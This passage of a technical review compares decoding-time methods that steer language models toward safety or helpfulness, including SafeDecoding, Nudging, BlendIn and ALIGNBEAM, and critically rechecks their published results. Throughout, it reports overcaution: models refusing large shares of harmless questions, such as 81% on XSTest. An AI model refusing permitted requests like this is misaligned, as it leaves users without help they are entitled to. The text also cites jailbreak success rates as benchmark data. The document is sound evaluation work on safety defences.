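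Banerjee and colleagues' harmful-answer rates are not comparable with those in Xu and colleagues' study. On AdvBench, Xu and colleagues found no harmful answers from the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Banerjee and colleagues found 20%. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each response raised ethical concerns, which is broader than Xu and colleagues' criterion, the absence of a refusal phrase.

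### How both results can be true

General helpfulness tests contain few borderline requests. Maths problems don't prompt either copy of the model to refuse, so SafeDecoding changes little. Banerjee and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the version of SafeDecoding that refused four fifths of XSTest's harmless questions solved almost as many GSM8K maths problems as the unmodified model.

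Helpfulness scores fall noticeably once refusals become common. In Xu and colleagues' tests, having Llama-2 check its own output for harm reduced its MT-Bench score to 1.31. With SafeDecoding, its helpfulness rating on Just-Eval fell only from 4.15 to 3.93. New refusals on about 7% of the instructions would account for that fall if each received the lowest mark and no other answer changed.

Banerjee and colleagues were testing SafeDecoding as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to find its best settings. A second team obtained almost the same figure, though it was also testing a rival. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 45.11% for SafeDecoding on XSTest, but that is a share of all 450 prompts, including the harmful ones. It amounts to 203 refusals of the 250 harmless questions, or 81%.

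Other evidence suggests that these later versions of SafeDecoding were more aggressive than the original. By the same conversion, Chiniya and colleagues' version refused about 68% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real conversations with a chatbot. A model that refused that much could hardly have kept its MT-Bench score. Wang and colleagues also reran SafeDecoding, with little tuning, and applied it to the first four tokens instead of two. Just-Eval scores fell from 4.34 to 3.92 on Qwen2-7B and from 4.36 to 2.74 on a version of Llama-3-8B whose safety training other developers had removed.

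The over-refusal result also depends on the test. Banerjee and colleagues included OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words, where SafeDecoding scored 0.10 and the unmodified model scored 0.14. These appear to be refusal rates, and if so, SafeDecoding slightly reduced over-refusal on OKTest. There is strong evidence that SafeDecoding can cause severe over-refusal on XSTest, but weaker evidence about how often users would encounter it. An operator would have to test the particular safety-tuned copy they intend to use.

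### Removing a general bias towards refusal

Safety training can also make a model more likely to refuse regardless of the request. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, measured this with 500 prompts made of random tokens. Although these prompts contained no request, safety training had clearly raised the logits of words that begin a refusal. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such words did not eliminate the effect.

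Their method, Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference, averages the change over the random prompts:

bias(token) = average of (logit after safety training − logit before)

It computes a separate bias for each of the first 20 positions in an answer and subtracts it from the logits during generation. After storing the biases, it needs no second model.

Suppose "Here" has a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of 1 before safety training, and the training adds a bias of 2 to "Sorry" on random prompts. On an ordinary request, "Sorry" rises to 3 and the model refuses. Subtracting the bias brings it back to 1, and the model answers. On a harmful request, training might add 6, raising "Sorry" to 7. Subtracting the bias leaves it at 5, so the model still refuses.

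Tran and colleagues tested this on a copy of Alpaca-7B that they had trained first for helpfulness and then for safety. With one strong safety setting, the correction raised the model's win rate over its starting version from 59% to 67%, as judged by GPT-4. Safety stayed high on 4,488 harmful prompts in 66 categories, according to a separate safety classifier. The improvement held over a range of training settings but was smaller for models that had become very unhelpful. Some of those models' answers lost the apologetic opening but were still useless.

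The helpfulness prompts came from AlpacaEval, which is not designed to include borderline requests. The correction may help less with those. If the word "kill" in a question about software adds 4 to the logit of "Sorry", subtracting the average of 2 still leaves that logit at 3, above "Here". Röttger and colleagues think most failures on XSTest come from oversensitivity to particular words, which is a different fault from a bias that appears on random prompts.

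### Adjusting the strength to the request

SafeDecoding uses the same strength for every request. SecDecoding makes it depend on how much two small guidance models disagree. One is an ordinary model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other is a copy fine-tuned on 36 refusals of harmful requests and 18 answers to harmless ones. SecDecoding adds the difference between their logits to the large model's logits, multiplied by

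strength = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the answer, and d measures how far the two small models differ on a list of words typical of refusing or agreeing. The strength at the first token is about 1 if d is 0.01 and 9.9 if d is 0.5. The last factor gradually reduces the strength to 37% of its initial value by the 21st token.

Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack. Two of the models below are "uncensored", meaning other developers had removed most of their safety training. TruthfulQA refers to the multiple-choice version of the benchmark.

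| Model | Attacks succeeding, unmodified (%) | With SecDecoding (%) | Just-Eval, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68 | 1 | 4.34, 4.32 | 57.5, 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, uncensored | 63 | 3 | 4.36, 4.20 | 51.9, 43.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, uncensored | 90 | 12 | 4.68, 4.35 | 66.2, 54.4 |

The paper reports an average of 3.80 for the steered 8B model, but its five component scores average 4.20. On Qwen2-7B, the method was very effective, with almost no loss on these measures. On the Llama models, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 9 and 12 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of minimal loss. Much of the safety gain on those models made up for safety training that someone had removed. With the standard Qwen2-72B-Instruct, attacks succeeded only 9% of the time before the intervention and 2% after.

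The attack figures again come from a phrase search, this time on answers of at most 32 tokens, which is too short to catch many answers that refuse first and comply later. The search can also count harmless replies as successful attacks. Wang and colleagues found this with defences that reword the request, which sometimes confused the model.

None of the paper's three helpfulness tests targets over-refusal. A borderline request might still trigger a strong intervention, because the intervention's strength rises quickly with disagreement and is already 8.6 at d = 0.2. Whether SecDecoding avoids SafeDecoding's problem therefore depends on whether a very small model can distinguish borderline requests from harmful ones.

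### Checking the request before answering

Gradient-Controlled Decoding decides whether to refuse a request before the model starts its answer. It computes gradients for the replies "Sure" and "Sorry", which show how the model's weights would have to change to make each reply more likely. GradSafe, the earlier detector it builds on, uses only "Sure". The new method compares both gradients with those for ten harmful example prompts, using only the parts of the network that best separate these prompts from ten harmless ones. It flags a request only if both comparisons exceed their thresholds, and then forces the answer to begin with "Sorry, I can't". The check adds about 15 milliseconds but requires access to the weights.

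Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false alarms than GradSafe. The next table converts their results into shares of the harmless and harmful prompts.

| Test set | Detector | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | Harmful prompts missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 12.8 | 5.0 |
| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 1.7 | 33.6 |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 2.7 | 27.3 |

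The new detector raised fewer false alarms only on XSTest, where it also missed more harmful prompts. On ToxicChat, it missed fewer harmful prompts but raised more false alarms. In both cases it traded one kind of error for the other, and GradSafe might have done the same with a different threshold. The paper describes the thresholds as chosen on the 20 example prompts, but it also shows them being chosen on curves for XSTest and ToxicChat. If the team tuned the thresholds on the test prompts, the results look better than they would on new prompts.

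The XSTest figures match the paper's separate results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. On four other Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the detector flagged between 10% and 16% of the harmless questions, including one about how to get scissors. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples from sensitive areas such as health and law, although in the GradSafe results they cite, the number of harmless examples made little difference to detection.

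The low false-alarm rate probably describes only the detector, not the whole system. Requests that pass the check go to the ordinary model, which can still refuse them. The precision and recall reported for greedy decoding imply that the unmodified model refused about 46% of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. (The printed false-positive rate can't be right, because it would require 259 refusals.) The detector can only add refusals, so users would see a refusal rate on harmless questions far above the 6% in the table.

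## Testing whether gains hold across model families

Most decoding-time methods were developed on one or two model families. An operator who wants to use one on another family needs to know whether it works with its original setting and whether it works after refitting to the new model. If the method uses a guidance model, the operator also needs to know whether that model can guide one from a different family. A good average does not answer these questions. SDA's net win rates for harmlessness on HarmfulQA, for example, ranged from −8.6% to 25.0% across eight models. All the tests described here used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters.

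### Refitting a method and reusing its settings

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retuned DoLa for each of ten models, searching over the range of layers to contrast and the plausibility threshold. The table shows TruthfulQA's two multiple-choice scores, MC1 and the true answers' share of the total probability.

| Model | MC1, ordinary (%) | MC1, DoLa (%) | True share, ordinary (%) | True share, DoLa (%) |
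|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 | 32 | 41 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 43 | 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 54 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 49 | 49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 56 | 56 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 63 | 46 |

DoLa clearly helped only the original LLaMA and Pythia. The average change in MC1 is −0.1 points, but individual changes range from −5 to +6. The team chose each model's best setting by its MC1 score on the same test, which favours DoLa.

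Part of DoLa's original multiple-choice gain came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues added up raw contrast scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. With correct scoring, the increase in the true answers' share of probability on LLaMA 7B shrinks from 23 points to 11.

DoLa relies on the right answer gaining probability in later layers than the wrong one. In the newer models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, both answers had low probabilities until a late layer and then rose together, so an earlier layer offered little useful contrast. The researchers suspected that the cause was a recent training practice, a second round of pretraining on better text. But OLMo, the only model they examined with public checkpoints, showed the late rise well before its second round. They also found no architectural feature that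 explained the differences.

The same study shows how much a fixed setting can hurt performance. It tested function vectors on 36 models and 11 tasks. A function vector condenses worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, into a vector that an operator adds to the activations instead of putting the examples in the prompt. With settings close to those of the original work, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples. Searching over the vector's strength and the number of attention heads used to build it raised that share to 52%, which is an optimistic estimate because the search used the test words.

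### A test plan

A test across families should keep these questions apart and show the failures as clearly as the average.

1. Choose models from at least three families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Treat generations with different tokenisers or training, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, as separate cases.
2. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set. Choose the intervention strength for the first model on the tuning set.
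3. Run every other model at that same strength, then again at a strength retuned on its own tuning results. Give simple baselines, such as a prompt or a lower temperature, the same amount of tuning.
4. If the method uses a guidance model, test every guide with every main model. Also test the main model alone, the guide alone and the main model's instruction-tuned version.
5. Measure helpfulness, truthfulness, harmful answers and over-refusal on the full test sets. Read a sample of answers from each family to check that the scoring works for all of them.
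6. For each model, report the change from ordinary decoding in percentage points, with a 95% interval calculated on the same prompts. Beside the average, give the worst result and the number of models that got worse.

If retuning the method for the new family restores a lost gain, the original setting was the problem. Otherwise, the method probably relies on something the new family lacks, as DoLa seems to.

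Testing three model families can reveal that a method fails, but can't prove that it works in general. If the method had no effect and each family's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would still rise one time in eight. Testing several sizes of one model provides less evidence than testing several families, because the sizes share training data and training methods. The worst result may also be due to chance. Among 20 comparisons with no real effect, about one 95% interval will exclude zero, so it is worth repeating the test on fresh prompts after an alarming result before abandoning the method.

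### Nudging

Nudging suits such a test because its two models do not need to share a vocabulary. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small instruction-tuned model to guide a large base model. The base model writes by greedy decoding as long as the probability of its top token stays above a threshold. When it drops below, the guide supplies the next word, and the base model continues from there. Passing whole words instead of tokens avoids most tokeniser problems. At each intervention the guide also writes a few tokens ahead. If the guide finishes the answer within those tokens, the method appends its text and stops.

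The method relies on base models being uncertain at the points where instruction tuning would change their behaviour. On GSM8K, when Llama-2-70B's top token had a probability below 0.1, the chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. Most words the guide supplies are openings, list numbers and transitions, such as "Sure" or "So".

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and general knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy.

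| Main model and guide | Main model alone (%) | Guide alone (%) | Nudging (%) | Main model's tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, guide 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B, guide 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B, guide 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging's gain over the guide alone, 9 to 15 points, is a fairer measure than its gain over the base model, because anyone using Nudging already has the guide. The base models score very low partly because they often do not follow the instruction. Nudging scored below the unaided base model in four of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, OLMo's score on questions about dates fell from 15.2% to 6.0%.

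The researchers used a threshold of 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families because these gave the best results. Performance varied little for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, so the choice of threshold probably matters less than the choice of strength in activation steering. A fixed prompt with three worked examples transferred less well across families. It averaged 47.6% on Llama-2 and 59.8% on Gemma-2 but only 16.2% on OLMo, which began refusing harmless questions.

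Guides from other model families also improved accuracy on GSM8K. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the problems alone, 43.3% with a 7B OLMo guide, 65.3% with a 7B Llama-2 guide and 74.6% with a 2B guide from its own family. On MMLU, accuracy was similar with all three guides, at 64% to 67%. GPT-4o rated nudged models about as safe as their tuned versions. None of these tests was designed to measure over-refusal.

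### BlendIn's re-test of Nudging

Two years later, *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) re-tested Nudging on newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Each of three small tuned models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, guided each of three base models with 8 or 9 billion, giving nine pairs. The base models' instruction-tuned versions served as a reference. The six benchmarks covered maths, knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and safety.

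Some pairs gained and others lost. The next table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems for two of the base models.

| Base model | No guide (%) | Qwen guide (%) | Gemma guide (%) | Llama guide (%) | Tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 27 | 59 | 58 | 87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32 | 54 | 66 | 67 | 86 |

The gains here depended on which guide was used, not on whether it came from the same family as the base model. The Gemma guide gave Llama three times the gain that the Qwen guide did. Qwen guides also failed with the Qwen base model on all six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a Gemma guide raised the same Qwen model's accuracy by 23 points, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the Qwen guides' failure there. Even the best pairs stayed about 20 points or more below the tuned versions, whereas Nudging had roughly matched them in 2024. Fei and colleagues had anticipated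 this limit. They noted that developers now often use later training to add skills such as maths, which a few transition words from a guide may not supply.

Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse. The correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, and results were generally poor when the guide supplied more than 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues think that a bad suggestion leaves the base model less certain about what follows, which triggers more interventions. Simply limiting the number of interventions does not help. When they rejected all further guidance once its share passed 15%, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2 to 9 points for all four pairs tested. An operator can still check a small sample for a high intervention rate, which is a warning sign of poor results.

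The researchers also checked whether mismatched vocabularies explained the failures. For each pair, they measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens. This share did not significantly predict performance on any benchmark. But with only nine pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The share also measures whether the two models predict similar words, which is not quite the same as whether their tokenisers are compatible.

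### BlendIn's formula

BlendIn is the team's modification of Nudging. When the base model's top probability is below 0.4, BlendIn averages the two models' distributions instead of accepting the guide's token outright:

p_blend(token) = α × p_guide(token) + (1 − α) × p_base(token)

The token with the highest blended probability comes next. The guide's weight α is

α = g / (b + g) + 0.1 × p_base(guide's top token)

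where g and b are the top probabilities of the guide and the base model, and α cannot exceed 1. A guide that is more confident than the base model gets more than half the weight. The last term adds a little more if the base model also finds the guide's choice plausible.

Suppose the next word in a maths solution should be "plus". The base model gives "plus" a probability of 0.38 and "minus" 0.10, while the guide gives "plus" 0.30 and "minus" 0.35. Nudging would insert "minus". BlendIn would avoid the error because it sets α, the guide's weight, to 0.35 / 0.73 + 0.01 = 0.49, which gives "plus" a blended score of 0.34 and "minus" 0.22.

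BlendIn still picks a wrong token when the guide gives it a high probability. If the guide gives "minus" 0.70 and "plus" 0.10, for example, α rises to 0.66 and the blended probabilities are 0.50 for "minus" and 0.20 for "plus". When both models share a vocabulary, BlendIn always picks the guide's top token once the guide gives it more than about 0.63, because α is then at least 0.61 and any other token gets at most 0.37 from the guide and 0.40 from the base model. BlendIn can therefore differ from Nudging only where neither model gives any token a high probability, which limits how much it can improve on Nudging.

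### How a 33% gain disappears

The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 50%. These are relative gains on samples of 100 prompts. The table compares them with the paper's results on full test sets and includes the margin of error for each score.

| Guide → base model | Benchmark | 100 prompts: Nudging, BlendIn (%) | Full set: Nudging, BlendIn (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | GSM8K | 27, 31 | 29, 29 | 2.4 |
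| Qwen → Llama | TruthfulQA | 48, 50 | 46, 47 | 3.4 |
| Qwen → Llama | XSTest | 3, 4 | 52, 54 | 6.2 |
| Qwen → Gemma | GSM8K | 54, 56 | 50, 50 | 2.7 |
| Llama → Gemma | XSTest | 10, 15 | 90, 90 | 3.7 |

The "+33%" for Qwen and Llama on XSTest is a rise from 3% to 4%, or one more correct answer out of 100. The "+50%" for Llama and Gemma is five more correct answers. On the full sets, six of the nine comparisons are exact ties and the other three favour BlendIn by 1 or 2 points, well within the margins of error. The paper does not give a confidence interval for the difference on the same prompts.

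A more serious problem is that the gap between the small-sample and full-set XSTest scores is far too large to be chance. Llama and Gemma scored 10% to 15% in the small sample and 90% on the full set. In the small sample, the small guides scored 94% and 96% alone, while the much larger tuned models scored 14% and 15%. The small-sample and full-set scores probably measure different things. The full-set margins of error correspond to about 250 prompts, the number of harmless questions in XSTest, so that score may be the share of harmless questions answered. The paper describes XSTest only as a set of adversarial safety prompts and does not explain the gap.

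The appendix also contradicts the main results for the Qwen and Llama pair at BlendIn's default settings on the full test sets. It lists 12% on GSM8K, 30% on TruthfulQA and 52% on XSTest, while the main results for what should be the same runs are 29%, 47% and 54%. If the appendix is right, default BlendIn is much worse than Nudging on the first two benchmarks. Another appendix table conflicts with the reported 40% relative gain on XSTest, from 10% to 14%, for a Gemma guide with a Gemma base model. In that table, both methods score 10%. Until someone reruns these tests, BlendIn's advantage over Nudging is unproven. The broader finding that the choice of guide matters has better support. With Nudging on the full test sets, Gemma-2-9B scored 59% on GSM8K with a Llama guide and 50% with a Qwen guide. On XSTest, it scored 90% with the Llama guide and 47% with the Qwen guide. Both gaps are well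 outside the margins of error.

### ALIGNBEAM

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) address safety with ALIGNBEAM, which lets one guide steer models with different tokenisers by translating its tokens. At each step it takes the guide's 50 most probable tokens, converts each to text and encodes that text with the main model's tokeniser. If the result is a single token, its score is

score = α × p_guide + (1 − α) × p_main

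with α = 0.5. ALIGNBEAM drops tokens that the main model's tokeniser splits into several pieces, about 12% of them for models from different families, and rescales the rest.

The method starts three candidate answers from the three highest-scoring tokens and mixes the guide's and main model's predictions for the first six tokens of each. The main model then finishes each answer alone, and a small LLM judge picks the safest. Suppose the guide gives "Sorry" 0.60 and "Sure" 0.10, while the main model gives them 0.05 and 0.70. Their mixed scores are 0.33 for "Sorry" and 0.40 for "Sure", so a single greedy answer would begin to comply. With three candidates, one starts with "Sorry", and the judge can choose that refusal.

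Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct guided every model in the main tests. In the table, the "refused" results come from a search for refusal phrases, and the "not harmful" results come from a trained classifier. Both measures use 687 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised in longer prompts.

| Main model | Refused, before → after (%) | Not harmful, before → after (%) | WildJailbreak refused, before → after (%) | Slowdown |
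|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 → 90.8 | 51.7 → 96.7 | 13.3 → 19.7 | 5.1× |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 34.5 → 88.5 | 53.4 → 96.5 | 14.1 → 16.2 | 4.9× |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 28.1 → 91.1 | 75.0 → 96.4 | 42.7 → 33.2 | 6.5× |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.5 → 76.4 | 45.7 → 89.8 | 11.5 → 15.0 | 6.6× |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 84.6 → 92.1 | 92.0 → 97.1 | 16.1 → 20.9 | – |

On direct requests, the gains are large for every model except Qwen3-8B-Base, which already refused most such requests. The gains are smaller when measured by the classifier than by the phrase search. Chawla and colleagues call the phrase-search gain a lower bound on the true gain, because the classifier counts a base model's incoherent replies as safe. But incoherent replies do no harm, so the classifier better measures the reduction in harmful answers. On WildJailbreak the method did little, probably because the harm can come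 after the six mixed tokens. The share of the finance model's replies that the classifier counted as safe also fell slightly there, from 43.2% to 41.4%, although the paper describes this as a rise.

The five pairs are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, since three of the main models are versions of Llama 3 and all five have the same guide. (The abstract on the conference page for *ALIGNBEAM* mentions seven pairs.)

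The safety gain came with more over-refusal. On OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.2% to 30.2% for the 70B version. The paper also reports an increase in XSTest refusals from 5.6% to 40.0% as over-refusal, but 200 of the 450 XSTest prompts are harmful, so a model that refused all of the harmful prompts and none of the others would score 44%.

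Measured task accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both GSM8K and MedQA, a medical exam. However, the team tested a lighter mode with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the guide, so the full safety setting's effect on accuracy is unknown. The MedQA result is weak evidence in any case, because the unmodified model scored 13.1%, below what random guessing should achieve on a multiple-choice exam of this kind.

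A cruder baseline, which forced every answer from Llama-3.1-8B to begin "I cannot comply with that request because", had similar refusal rates of 97.7% on AdvBench and 23.7% on OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 94.4% and 22.3% for ALIGNBEAM. These rates must count only the text after the forced opening, since every answer started with a refusal. That opening would also make the baseline useless in practice, so its similar scores show that a phrase search reveals little about the quality of the answers.

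### Why gains fail to transfer

Instruction tuning may already have supplied most of the benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ALIGNBEAM left the share of harmless responses to HarmBench's standard requests at 95.2%, and the classifier's score on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. Instruction tuning could also explain why DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding brought no gain on an instruction-tuned Llama in Sun's re-test. ALIGNBEAM's effect on over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is unclear, because two tables in the ALIGNBEAM paper give refusal rates of 15.1% and 44.8% on the same harmless prompts.

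Incompatible tokenisers can also prevent transfer. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) connects one model's late activations to another model through a linear map. This failed mostly on pairs whose tokenisers agreed least, and worked well on pairs of Qwen and Llama models, whose vocabularies overlap heavily. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed even with identical tokenisers. BlendIn and Nudging exchange words or probabilities rather than activations, so they may tolerate tokeniser mismatches that make the linear map fail.

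A weak guide can lead a model to refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Chawla and colleagues compared guides with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the main model. The small guide produced fewer refusals of HarmBench requests (70.7% against 94.6%) and more refusals of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts (62.8% against 41.1%). Tuning matters as well as size, since replacing the 3B guide with its untuned base version cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 94.4% to 69.4%.

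Some guides interfere with a model's decision to stop writing. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) applied BlendIn to Mathstral-7B, a maths model that solves 79.0% of GSM8K problems alone. Guides from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families left its accuracy at about 76%, but a Qwen guide reduced it to 27.7%. In 85% of the wrong answers with the Qwen guide, the correct number appeared earlier in the text, but the guide had kept the model writing past its solution and the scoring took the last number. The Llama and Gemma guides overrode the stop signal just as often, so the damage depended on what the model wrote next. The average over the four guides, 64%, would hide the difference between the Qwen guide and the other three.

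A steering strength tuned on one model can be far too high or too low for another. The same paper proposes CREST, which translates a safety direction from the guide model's activations into the main model's and adds it for 50 tokens when the answer seems to be heading towards harm. CREST scales the shift to the typical size of each model's activations, which should make strengths comparable, but Gan and colleagues still chose a maximum strength of 1.2 for their code and maths models and 0.02 for their medical one. ALIGNBEAM also needed adjusting for one model. DeepSeek-Math began with a refusal and then complied, until the team extended the mixing from 6 tokens to 20. Steering can also have opposite effects on two model families, whether the strength is fixed or retuned for each model. In the SteeringSafety tests, steering against hallucination with retuned strengths helped Llama but mostly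 made Gemma worse.

When a guide model comes from a different family, counting refusals by searching for set phrases can make a safety gain look like a loss. When Chawla and colleagues replaced ALIGNBEAM's Qwen guide with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate on AdvBench measured by phrase search fell from 17.5% to 7.1%, but the share of responses the classifier labelled harmless rose from 52.5% to 99.6%. The Llama guide phrased its refusals in ways that the search's list of 22 phrases did not include.
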